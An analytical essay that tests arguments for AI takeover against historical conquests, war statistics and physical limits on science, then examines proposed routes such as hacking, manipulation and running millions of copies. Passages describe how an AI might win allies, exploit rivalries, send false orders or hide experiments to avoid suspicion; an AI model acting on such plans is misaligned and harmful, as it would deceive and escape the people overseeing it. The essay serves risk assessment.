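Grace distinguishes the idea that whoever has more control now will tend to gain still more from the idea that the more intelligent side will gain even when its rival starts with more of everything else. She knows of no reason to believe the second idea. B needs something like it, and it would be true if intelligence brought a lasting advantage in the rate of growth. If people started with 1,000 times an AI's resources, and theirs grew by 5% a year while the AI's grew by 20%, the AI would catch up in about 52 years. With such an advantage it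 would eventually overcome any starting lead, provided that people let the growth continue and that the AI, rather than its owners, kept the gains. Very intelligent people rarely achieve much of this kind of growth, but they work for only a few decades and can't leave their abilities to their heirs, whereas an AI could keep its abilities for as long as someone ran the servers.

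## What do historical conquests by small forces show?

In the early sixteenth century, a few European expeditions, each with hundreds of men, defeated states with far more people and wealth. Some writers on AI cite these conquests as evidence that an agent can overcome a huge starting disadvantage without spending decades building up its resources. There is no good reason to think the conquerors were naturally more intelligent than the people they conquered, and the two sides differed in technology, organisation, experience and immunity to disease. The conquests are therefore not direct evidence of what greater intelligence would achieve, but they can help us judge whether an attacker needs resources comparable to its opponents' and what it might use instead.

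### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three such expeditions to answer the view that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and had not studied the cases closely, and a few of his details need correcting.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, fewer than twenty horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million subjects, many of whom resented its rule. Cortés fought some of the peoples he met on his way inland and allied with others. In the capital, Tenochtitlan, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for some months. His expedition was illegal, and the governor of Cuba sent a force twice its size to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors.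 While he was away, his men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival and the city revolted. The Spaniards fled in mid-1520 with heavy losses. In May 1521 Cortés attacked the city with about 1,000 Spaniards, 13 boats and 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The city fell that August, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies.

Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. The emperor Atahualpa had just defeated his brother in a civil war and agreed to meet the strangers, who said they came in peace. Pizarro ambushed him, killed much of his retinue and took him prisoner. For months the Spaniards gave orders through Atahualpa. Then they killed him, took the city of Cuzco with the help of some Inca generals, and ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and rebelled. His forces wiped out four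 columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought a civil war among themselves and did not finish the conquest until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, set out to capture the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. His opponents had gunpowder, sometimes more cannon than he did, and neither plague nor civil war had weakened them. Like Cortés, he depended on local allies, but he had more support from home. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, which overstates his success. That year he attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed when his men's scaling ladders broke. The Portuguese never closed the Red Sea to their rivals.

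### A modest edge

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with technology and cunning that are "better but not that much better" than its opponents'. In a later comment he described the region as 10,000 times the size of the force. He therefore thinks an AI might need only about as large an advantage over people as Cortés had over the Aztecs, rather than swarms of tiny robots or the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

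Kokotajlo doubts that technology explains all of that advantage. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He guesses that the Spaniards were also better at strategy and diplomacy, having learned this from earlier conquests. In a follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he reports that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés, while the Incas had heard nothing of what happened to the Aztecs. Pizarro knew that a few men could seize an emperor in front of his army, but the Inca emperor Atahualpa was unaware of this danger, and his retinue came to their meeting unarmed.

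If this is right, the advantage that B attributes to intelligence came from experience. Kokotajlo grants that no AI would have practised taking over the world, but suggests that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits". Much of the critics' doubt about B is about whether intelligence can replace experience, and the three cases provide no evidence on that question. An AI could read about Cortés, which would give it some of what Pizarro got from talking to him, but its opponents could read the same books.

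The result of the thought experiment may also have a simpler explanation. Five hundred warriors from one Mexican city would have belonged to a known rival, and other cities might have feared them more than they feared a few strangers. The Spaniards may have found allies partly because they didn't look able to rule the country by themselves.

### Whose war was it?

In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent histories and calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. Matthew Restall, whose *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* is the best known of the eight, argues that a significant number of the conquistadors were Black Africans and many more Indigenous. He now regrets writing of "native allies", because local leaders often began the alliances themselves. Stefan Rinke, also reviewed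 by Dyck, describes the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples. The Tlaxcalans and others joined the Spaniards because they found the Spaniards useful for their own ends.

Kokotajlo's own figures support the historians. Only about one in 80 to one in 200 of the attackers in 1521 was Spanish, and the two armies were roughly similar in size. One large coalition, which included a small and unusually well-equipped contingent, defeated another. This is much less surprising than 500 men defeating millions, and it is poor evidence that a small force can win by fighting.

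The Spanish conquest of Mexico is better evidence that a small partner can end up in charge of a large alliance. The Tlaxcalans had far more soldiers than the Spaniards, yet the Spaniards came to rule the region. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited quarrels among the Spaniards the way the Spaniards exploited quarrels among the locals, and admits that cunning is only part of the answer. Distance was probably another part, since more Spaniards could keep arriving by sea, whereas no Mexican ruler could threaten Spain. Spanish control also took a long time to build. One of the seven myths Restall rejects is that the conquest was complete at any point in the sixteenth century, and for decades people who disliked Spanish rule had chances to resist it.

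Kokotajlo later read several histories and decided his claims held up. For Mexico and Peru he relied heavily on William Prescott, the nineteenth-century historian named in Dyck's title, who made brave and resourceful Europeans the main actors. Dyck complains that many histories of the conquest mostly rework Cortés's letters. Cortés had disobeyed his superiors and needed the king's pardon, so he had a strong reason to present his luck as planning. So the evidence for Spanish cunning is weaker than the evidence for horses and steel.

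### Disease and the 90% argument

One of Kokotajlo's readers objected that epidemics, above all smallpox, had destroyed these societies' ability to act. By some estimates, Old World diseases eventually killed 90% or more of the people of the Americas. On this view, technology and strategy contributed relatively little to the outcome, and anyone worried about AI should think about engineered pandemics instead.

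Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Albuquerque. He also argued that even if disease killed 90% of a local population, the invaders would have been vastly outnumbered. If the population was originally 10,000 times the size of the invading force, for example, the survivors would still have outnumbered the invaders 1,000 to one.

A state that loses 90% of its people could lose much more than the 90% of its strength that the second reply assumes. Suppose an order to mobilise has to pass through four officials, and each has a 90% chance of being dead or disabled. The order then has a 0.1^4, or one in 10,000, chance of getting through. Only a tenth of the soldiers are left to receive it, so on average the state can call up one soldier for every 100,000 it had before. That would cancel even a 10,000-fold advantage. The reader had something like this in mind when he said that a society with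 such losses is hardly a civilisation any more.

The 90% argument doesn't work if the epidemic also breaks the chain of command, but in both empires the chain of command seems to have survived well enough to matter. The 90% figure describes the toll of many epidemics over generations, and Kokotajlo puts the early loss closer to half. In Mexico, smallpox arrived only after Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage. It killed the next emperor, but the Aztecs replaced him and fielded a very large army in 1521. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed an emperor and his heir, which helped to start a civil war, but Atahualpa had won that war by the time Pizarro arrived. Pizarro could rule through the captive Atahualpa only because people still carried out Atahualpa's orders.

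Disease may have mattered more for what happened after the victories. Smallpox killed the Spaniards' allies as well as their enemies, but relatively few Spaniards. In a coalition of 1,000 Spaniards and 100,000 allies, the Spaniards' share would rise from about 1% to about 9% if disease killed nine-tenths of the allies and none of the Spaniards. Kokotajlo suggests that disease may have helped the Spaniards to betray their allies and dominate the region. He once qualified his conclusion with "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew the qualification after reading more history. He should probably have kept it, because his only case without an epidemic is Albuquerque, who captured ports rather than an empire.

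### Guns, ships and deference

Historians also disagree about how large the Europeans' military advantage was. According to the "military revolution" thesis, Europe became dominant because guns and new fortresses forced its rulers to raise ever larger and better-trained armies between 1450 and 1750 (summarised in Kinkel's 2019 review of Jason Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*). In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman attributes the advantage to constant competition among European rulers. As a result, according to the New York Journal of Books, Europeans with gunpowder and warships could often dictate terms even to the great powers of Asia.

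Sharman (2018), in *Myths of military revolution*, replies that European expeditions overseas lacked the features that defined this revolution in Europe. He argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded because they won local support and allies, and especially because they deferred to powerful states. They did not try to conquer Japan, for example. According to HistoryNet, only the greatest European captains, with their full armies, could have had a chance in Japan's major battles of 1575 and 1600, and China was also too strong to challenge on its own territory.

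Both historians can be partly right about Albuquerque. His ships and guns gave him an advantage at sea, and he used it to take places that a fleet could reach. He did not conquer the empires behind them, whose rulers drew most of their wealth from land. Sharman's account therefore weakens the analogy with AI takeover, because Albuquerque's small force won a profitable position but did not take over the region.

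Kokotajlo denies that he picked only successes, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas and there was only one Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to try to control. But other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528. He had horses and steel, and he knew how Cortés had succeeded. But he found no rich capital to seize and made no lasting alliance, and only four of his men reached Mexico, eight years later. A commenter on *Predictions questions about conquistadors* adds that the Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who were already divided into many small states and had no single ruler to capture.

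### Wars chosen without regard to the winner

A fairer test would include wars regardless of who won. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) selected wars between very unequal sides from a standard list of wars since 1800. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because great powers have other commitments. He included a war if the stronger side had at least five times the weaker side's power after this adjustment. The book version covers 200 wars up to 2003. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, and its share of victories fell steadily over time.

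| Period | Number of wars | Strong side won | Weak side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

Arreguín-Toft explains the results by whether the two sides used the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, as in a pitched battle. An indirect strategy aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight, as guerrillas do by harassing an occupying army, or as a strong side does by bombing or killing civilians. The strong side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weak side won 63% of those in which they used opposite kinds. Wars of the second type also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average against 2.7, and a long war favours the weak side because the strong side's public or elites lose patience.

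Strategy seems to matter a great deal, but it explains little of the rise in weak sides' victories. The share of wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches rose from 5.9% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22.2% after 1950. If the win rates for each type of war had stayed the same, this change would have raised the weak sides' share of victories from about 26% to about 33%. The actual share rose from 12% to 51%. Nationalism, the spread of modern weapons or a declining willingness to hold colonies may account for much of the rest.

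These figures don't measure the chance that a small attacker conquers a large society, because the strong side attacked in most of the wars and only eleven began with an attack by the weak side. When the weak side won, it was usually by surviving, and Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates as defeats for the strong side. The gaps are also smaller than they sound. A side with 3.2 times its opponent's population and 3.2 times its army would qualify as strong, because 3.2 × 3.2 is about 10, and half of that is 5. Cortés's 500 men faced a much larger gap before they found allies.

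### Vietnam

The Vietnam War shows how a stronger side can win battles and still fail to gain control. The United States aimed to preserve a non-communist South Vietnam. In 1965 it had about ten times North Vietnam's population and armed forces, which made it about 50 times as powerful by Arreguín-Toft's measure.

The United States began by bombing North Vietnam for more than three years to make its leaders stop supporting the guerrillas in the South. The North's leaders defended the country with fighter aircraft and missiles and never considered changing their aims. In his reports, the American defence secretary put the military value of the destroyed targets at zero. On the ground, American troops won the pitched battles overwhelmingly. The North Vietnamese studied these defeats and adapted. They fought so close to American units that the Americans could not safely use artillery or aircraft,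 and they shifted resources to the guerrilla war. Against the guerrillas, the Americans relied on heavy firepower, which killed many civilians, and the balance slowly moved towards the guerrillas. American forces left in 1973, and the North conquered the South two years later.

If an AI wanted to rule people rather than kill them, superior weapons might leave it with the same problem the Americans had in Vietnam. But guerrillas depend on their enemy's restraint. Arreguín-Toft expects a strong side to defeat them if it is willing to attack the civilians who feed and hide them. An AI without moral restraint and with no public at home to tire of the war would lack the weaknesses that defeated the Americans. It would first have to become the strong side, however, and the Vietnam War doesn't show how it would do that.

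### What an AI could copy

Of the conquerors' methods, finding allies seems the easiest for an AI to copy. An AI that gave one faction useful military or political advice would not need its own army. Kokotajlo imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers gradually become the real rulers of the winning side. The nearest precedent may be the British East India Company's victory at Plassey in 1757. The Company's commander, Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal after secretly arranging for Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, to hold back his troops. Within eight years the Company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes. But the Company had its own soldiers and money, and an AI would need something comparable to stop its allies from discarding it once they had won.

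All three conquerors also exploited existing divisions. An AI would find plenty of rivalries among states, companies and political parties, and it could study them in far more detail than Cortés could when he landed. But these rivalries would help the AI only if some of the rivals preferred working with it to working with each other. People might or might not drop their quarrels if they recognised a common threat.

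Capturing a leader would be harder for an AI to copy. It worked in Peru because the whole empire obeyed one man. It worked less well in Mexico, where the people of Tenochtitlan eventually revolted while the Spaniards still held Moctezuma. Many modern states have deputies and rules of succession. An AI could try blackmail, or send false orders in a leader's name, but the orders would work only until somebody checked them.

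Surprise was probably the advantage the conquerors could lose most easily. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors* Kokotajlo reports that the Aztecs learned how to fight the Spaniards fairly quickly, but only by losing battles. He has also contrasted the Incas with the Japanese of the 1850s, who followed events abroad through Dutch traders and knew in advance that an American fleet was coming. Japan kept its independence, though he thinks other causes may have mattered more. An AI trained on human writing might understand people far better than they understood it, but that advantage would shrink each time people noticed and studied a failed attempt at conquest.

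The conquerors also had bodies, food and weapons from the start. After Cortés destroyed his ships to stop his men from retreating, they could still march, fight and eat what local people gave them or what they took. An AI would first have to find people or machines to do physical tasks for it.

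## What can an agent not learn or build by thinking alone?

In many takeover stories, an AI without a body gets whatever it lacks by thinking. MIRI similarly argues that fast thought would produce science, which would produce weapons. How plausible these accounts are depends on how much science and engineering an agent can do by thinking alone.

### Knowledge that needs an experiment

Kelly's 2008 post on The Technium quotes one of these stories. An AI works out how proteins fold within hours, emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and two days later has the parts of a device that can build more advanced devices. Kelly objects that science needs experiments as well as thought. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles, he writes, without a collider to smash them together. Experiments on living things take days, months or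 years, because thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. In his 2017 essay on The Technium, he adds that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. Somebody then has to check, at the real thing's pace, that the missing part didn't matter.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that people often have all the evidence they need and still miss the answer. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows, nobody flew in one until 1783. A cleverer agent might find many such ideas without experimenting. When it did need experiments, it could choose better ones and run them faster, more efficiently or in parallel.

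These savings can be very large. Suppose one of 1,024 compounds kills a microbe, and each test takes a week. A researcher who tests the compounds one by one will need about 512 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. A cleverer researcher, who tests half of them in a single mixture, then half of whichever half contains the right compound, and so on, will finish in ten weeks. A researcher with 1,024 dishes can test all the compounds at once and finish in one week. But neither cleverness nor equipment can bring the time below a week.

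Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery considerably, so the two sides mainly disagree about how much. If a project needs four years of thought and six years of waiting for results, infinitely fast thought shortens it from ten years to six. If better experiments also remove nine-tenths of the waiting, the project takes about seven months. Nobody knows the corresponding figures for developing a new weapon.

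### How much can a fast mind infer from a little data?

Yudkowsky thinks people badly underestimate how far a small amount of data can go. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, humans have an average IQ of 140 on today's scale. One day stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and over about six weeks they spell out some four million binary digits. People recognise these as a picture of another universe. More pictures arrive every ten years, and people gradually work out that universe's physics. They conclude that its inhabitants are running the human world as a simulation. They talk these slow-witted aliens into giving them Internet access and trick one of them into mixing the ingredients of a nanomachine. The aliens are defeated only three days after they first speak to the humans, which is half a billion years in human time.

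Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He claims that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity, as a hypothesis, by the third frame. He grants that inference has a theoretical limit. On average, one bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so an agent needs at least ten bits to pick out one of 1,024 equally likely theories. But a webcam frame contains millions of bits, and he warns against assuming that a limit must be close to what people already achieve.

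*Think Twice* describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits. They already knew what Napoleon looked like, and picking one face out of a thousand familiar ones takes only ten bits. 168 bits would not have been enough to teach anyone a stranger's face. An agent can learn a lot from a little new data if it already has plenty of old data. An AI that has learned from most of what people have written has that old data only where people have already taken the measurements.

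A computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that the apple would not reveal even Newton's theory of gravity. In the video, two apples fall side by side and do not visibly move towards each other, which if anything counts against the idea that masses attract. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds, and a faint draught would hide the movement. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with a lead ball of about 160 kilograms and a cage to keep out the wind. Relativity would be even harder to detect. Near the Earth's surface, its predictions for a falling object differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre in a one-metre fall, while a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre.

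Many other explanations would fit the video just as well, such as a camera on an accelerating spaceship. titotal also asks readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then says that both are computer graphics made without using relativity. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* agrees that three frames leave far too many possible universes, and suggests that even titotal may overstate how many the frames rule out.

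Yudkowsky said only that the AI would be considering relativity. A good enough mathematician might write down Einstein's equations without any data, but would have no reason to rely on them, and designing a weapon requires reliable theories. The people in Yudkowsky's story don't win by inference alone either. They read the aliens' physics papers, which report experiments, and they need alien laboratories and an alien to mix the vials.

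Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a more general argument about data. He models prediction with Bayes' rule, in which the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing data *D* is

*P*(*H*|*D*) = *P*(*D*|*H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*D*)

An agent could predict better by calculating this more accurately or faster, starting with a better *P*(*H*), or getting better data. But its calculations can't get more accurate once they are exact, and its hardware limits its speed. It also has no rational way to improve its starting beliefs before it sees any evidence. The remaining option is better data, which it can get only by interacting with the world. Suppose two theories fit everything known about a new virus equally well, but one implies the virus is deadly and the other that it is mild. If the agent starts at 50% for each, it will stay there however long it thinks, but one test that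 is right 95% of the time would raise its confidence in one of them to 95%.

Benthall aims this argument at the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose an AI starts with an intelligence of 1 and its effort always equals its intelligence. After ten units of time, its intelligence will be about 22,000 if the resistance stays at 1, but only 11 if the resistance rises in step with intelligence.

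Benthall admits that this isn't decisive, and for the sake of argument he accepts that a system with a large enough lead would dominate. The limits he describes are also less restrictive than they sound. No system can calculate better than perfectly, but that doesn't tell us how far today's systems are from perfection, and Yudkowsky warned against assuming that it does. The shortage of data would also hamper an isolated machine much more than one with access to the Internet, cameras and laboratories.

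### Proteins as a test case

Kelly's opponents expected an AI to solve protein folding, and one largely did, so we can look at what it needed. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes, so no computer could try them all. Yet in an international contest in 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the contest's proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months. It has since predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins.

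AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from about 170,000 examples that scientists had measured over half a century and shared in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, rather than working them out from the laws of physics. At a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, the laboratory work cost about $17 billion. The program also compares each protein with related proteins from other species, so it uses the results of past evolution.

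This supports Kelly's view that somebody has to do the experiments. But it also shows how much a program can learn from the results, since AlphaFold has predicted more than a thousand structures for every one it learned from. An AI might make rapid progress in any field where people have already built up a large archive. In the story Kelly quotes, however, besides predicting how proteins fold, the AI has to design proteins that assemble into a working machine. It has no archive of molecular factories to learn from because nobody has built one.

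### Chaos

No measurement is precise enough to predict a chaotic system far ahead, because small errors grow by some factor at every step until prediction becomes useless. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an analysis for AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculates how soon this happens on a simplified pinball table, where a ball bounces without friction between three round bumpers.

Suppose we are slightly wrong about the ball's path. Because the bumper is curved, the ball will hit it at a different angle and leave in a different direction than we expected. By the time it reaches the next bumper, our error will have grown. If each bumper has radius *R* and the gaps between them are *L*, the error grows at every bounce by a factor *k* of at least 2*L*/*R*. Heninger takes *R* as 2 cm and *L* as 5 cm, which makes *k* equal to 5.

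An initial error of *δ* becomes *δk*^*n* after *n* bounces. If Δ is the largest error we can tolerate, our predictions fail when *δk*^*n* = Δ. Taking logarithms gives the number of bounces we can predict:

*n* = ln(Δ/*δ*) / ln(*k*)

If we know the ball's position to within the width of an atom, *δ* is 10^−10 metres. If we can tolerate an error of 2 cm, the radius of a bumper, then

*n* = ln(2 × 10^8) / ln(5) ≈ 11.9

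So after 12 bounces even a superintelligence couldn't tell whether the ball would hit the next bumper or miss it. A better camera wouldn't help, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more exactly we measure the ball's position, the less certain its velocity becomes.

The number of predictable bounces grows with the logarithm of precision, so even huge improvements in precision add few bounces. Someone who knows the position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about 3.3 bounces, and knowing it a million times more precisely adds only 8.6.

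*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, because people carry out plans despite living among chaotic systems. It also says there is no good reason to think that people have already found most of the regularities that would be useful to an AI, and that people can sometimes control what they can't predict. For example, a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

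Good pinball players mostly keep the ball away from the bumpers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* thinks control usually works this way, and that it is foolish to get into situations that demand genius.

We can also use the formula to work out how often a controller has to act. Suppose an agent can see the ball and nudge it back to within 0.1 mm of its intended path. If it does so every three bounces, the error never exceeds 12.5 mm (5^3 × 0.1 mm), and the agent can keep control indefinitely. If it can act only every four bounces, the error reaches 62.5 mm and the ball is lost. So the agent needs to predict the ball's path only as far as its next correction, but it must be able to make that correction.

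AI Impacts suggests that people, too, might be controllable even if nobody can predict them, as long as the controller can keep influencing them. An AI that talked to a politician every day could adjust its approach after each conversation. An AI that started a secret plan and then lost contact with it for months could not adjust it and would have to hope that nothing unexpected happened. Unlike pinballs, people may also notice the nudges and resist.

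### Problems that take too long to compute

Even perfect knowledge of the ball's starting position would not always be enough. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a pinball machine, devised by the physicist Cristopher Moore, whose bumpers can make the ball carry out the steps of any computer program. Predicting whether the ball will ever come out can therefore require predicting whether a program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

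Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, argues more broadly in *Can AI Solve Science?* that many systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning that neither people nor AIs can find out what these systems will do without in effect working through the steps. But he adds in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that every such system contains endless "pockets" where shortcuts exist, and that brains rely on these.

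Turing's proof rules out only a method that works for every program, and plenty of individual programs obviously stop. Most results about hard problems are limited in a similar way. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route that visits every city and returns home. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 routes, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost two years. With 25 cities it would need about ten million years. Most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly find the best route for every possible map. But a fast method can always find a route at most 50% longer than the best, as long as no detour is shorter than the direct road. Mathematicians have also found the exact answer for particular maps with tens of thousands of stops.

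Physics has many calculations of this kind. A material's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons can't have, and it determines properties such as the colour of an LED. In principle, solving a single equation gives the band gap, but describing just 28 electrons on a coarse grid, with ten points in each direction, takes 10^84 terms, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. The time needed grows with the cube of the number of electrons for a fast approximation, and with the fourth power for a more accurate one. Suppose that for 100 electrons the faster method takes a minute and the more accurate one takes 100 minutes.

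| Electrons | Cheap method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The method that needs less computation often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two. A full version of the more accurate method still misses by about 8% for diamond, a very simple crystal. Such errors could easily ruin a takeover plan that requires an AI to design an entirely new machine, atom by atom, and have it work the first time.

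This is good evidence about the methods people have now, but it doesn't prove that much better ones are impossible. Even simplified versions of protein folding are as hard in the worst case as the travelling salesman problem, yet AlphaFold does well on the proteins that living things make. Similarly good methods may or may not exist in titotal's field, and neither optimists nor sceptics can settle that with general arguments about intelligence.

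Engineers also rarely need an exact answer. They can use rough calculations to discard most of a thousand candidate materials, then make and measure the few that remain. And an agent that can choose its weapon can avoid designs that depend on intractable calculations.

Hard problems offer more protection when people choose them. A random password of ten lower-case letters and digits has about 3.7 × 10^15 possibilities, and no amount of intelligence improves the odds of guessing it on the first attempt. An AI might still trick someone into revealing the password, or find a flaw in the program that checks it.

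### Making things

Even with a correct design, an agent may need trial production to learn how to manufacture it reliably. An advanced computer chip goes through roughly 1,000 manufacturing steps over about three months. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, only 37% of the chips will work, whereas at 99.99% about 90% will. Engineers improve the steps through trial runs, and often can't tell what went wrong until a run ends. Twenty successive runs would take five years. An AI that found the same faults in four runs would still need a year, as well as a factory, ultra-pure chemicals and suppliers for the machines.

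AI systems have improved especially fast at mathematics and programming. A computer can check a formal proof or test a piece of software in seconds, so a system can learn from millions of attempts. Success in these fields is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will advance in laboratory science, where results take longer to arrive.

Robots can shorten the delay. In 2023 an automated laboratory in Berkeley attempted 58 materials that computers had predicted and reported making 41 of them in 17 days. But chemists who re-examined the results argued that it had made nothing new, mainly because its software had mistaken known compounds for the predicted ones. Better software could correct such mistakes, but it would not make a furnace heat samples any faster.

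Few of these limits rule out a takeover. An agent can't predict the thirteenth bounce, reliably guess a random password or choose between two theories that fit all its data equally well, but it could conquer people without doing any of these things. Delay matters more because it gives people time to notice. If a secret project needs 50 experiments and each has an independent 2% chance of arousing suspicion, the chance that at least one does so is about 64%. If better planning cuts the number to ten, the chance falls to about 18%. An AI that did research for a drug company might be able to run its experiments openly and hide only what it meant to do with the results.

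An AI without capable robots would also depend on people to run laboratories, mines and power stations. This would be a serious obstacle to killing everyone, since the AI's hardware would soon fail without them, but a much smaller obstacle to ruling people. Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour, and an AI could do the same if it could pay, deceive or threaten enough workers.

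## Which routes to taking over have been spelled out, and do they hold up?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave the best-known early answer to the demand for a mechanism. He listed six "cognitive superpowers", or kinds of task at which a superintelligence would greatly excel, and described what the superintelligence could get from each.

| Superpower | What it would give the AI |
|---|---|
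| Intelligence amplification | A smarter version of itself |
| Strategising | Plans that reach distant goals despite clever opponents |
| Social manipulation | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over governments |
| Hacking | Computing power, stolen money, control of infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | New weapons and means of surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Money to buy influence, services and materials |

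In Bostrom's outline, the AI makes itself smarter until it has all six abilities, then uses them to prepare for its treacherous turn. Bostrom explains what the AI would gain from each ability, but not how it would get from being good at hacking to controlling an army.

Scott Alexander loosely adapted his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) from Bostrom's book and added some of the missing steps. In its scenario, an AI with an Internet connection writes a virus that infects every computer and fills their spare memory with pieces of the AI, which together make up whole copies. This gives it control of those computers, including the ones that target nuclear weapons, and it bargains for the resources to build its own industry. Nearly every step is doubtful. Governments keep launch systems off the public Internet, and the leading models are probably too large to run this way. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo,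 Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an imaginary company's model takes up several terabytes. If it were split across 200 home computers, and each took a twentieth of a second to pass its results to the next, the AI would need ten seconds to produce each word.

A better example from the FAQ is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who started with only a post on an Internet forum and came to own billions of dollars' worth of the currency. This shows that someone can get rich online while staying anonymous, but the coins became valuable only because many people chose to use them. As far as anyone can tell, Nakamoto has never spent the fortune or used it to control a country.

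### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI systems no more capable than people could defeat humanity through numbers. He reasoned that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have enough computers to run a huge number of copies.

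Karnofsky took his framework from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. He supposed that training it would take 10^30 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and that each copy would need 10^14 FLOP a second. The computing used in training could therefore run one copy for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 317 million years. It could equally run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

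The more recent *AI 2027* imagines a company whose data centres would soon be able to train a model with 10^28 FLOP, a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure. By his arithmetic, that much computing would run only about 3.2 million copies for a year. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also expects millions of copies, based on the computer clusters projected for about 2027. But he thinks each could work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. At 100 times human speed, three million copies would do as much work as 300 million people.

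A faster copy uses more computing each second, so the two estimates agree only if a copy needs much less than Karnofsky allowed, which may well be true. Suppose a model uses 100 billion of its stored numbers to produce each word, with two operations per number. At ten words a second, which is faster than people talk, it would need 2 × 10^12 FLOP a second, a fiftieth of his allowance. Then 10^28 FLOP would run about 160 million copies for a year. Real data centres would run fewer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Still, the smaller training run and the lower computing needs of each copy roughly cancel out, so Karnofsky's total remains a reasonable guess, provided that each copy can do whatever a person can do from a computer. Tests of AI systems are a better guide to that than the number of copies.

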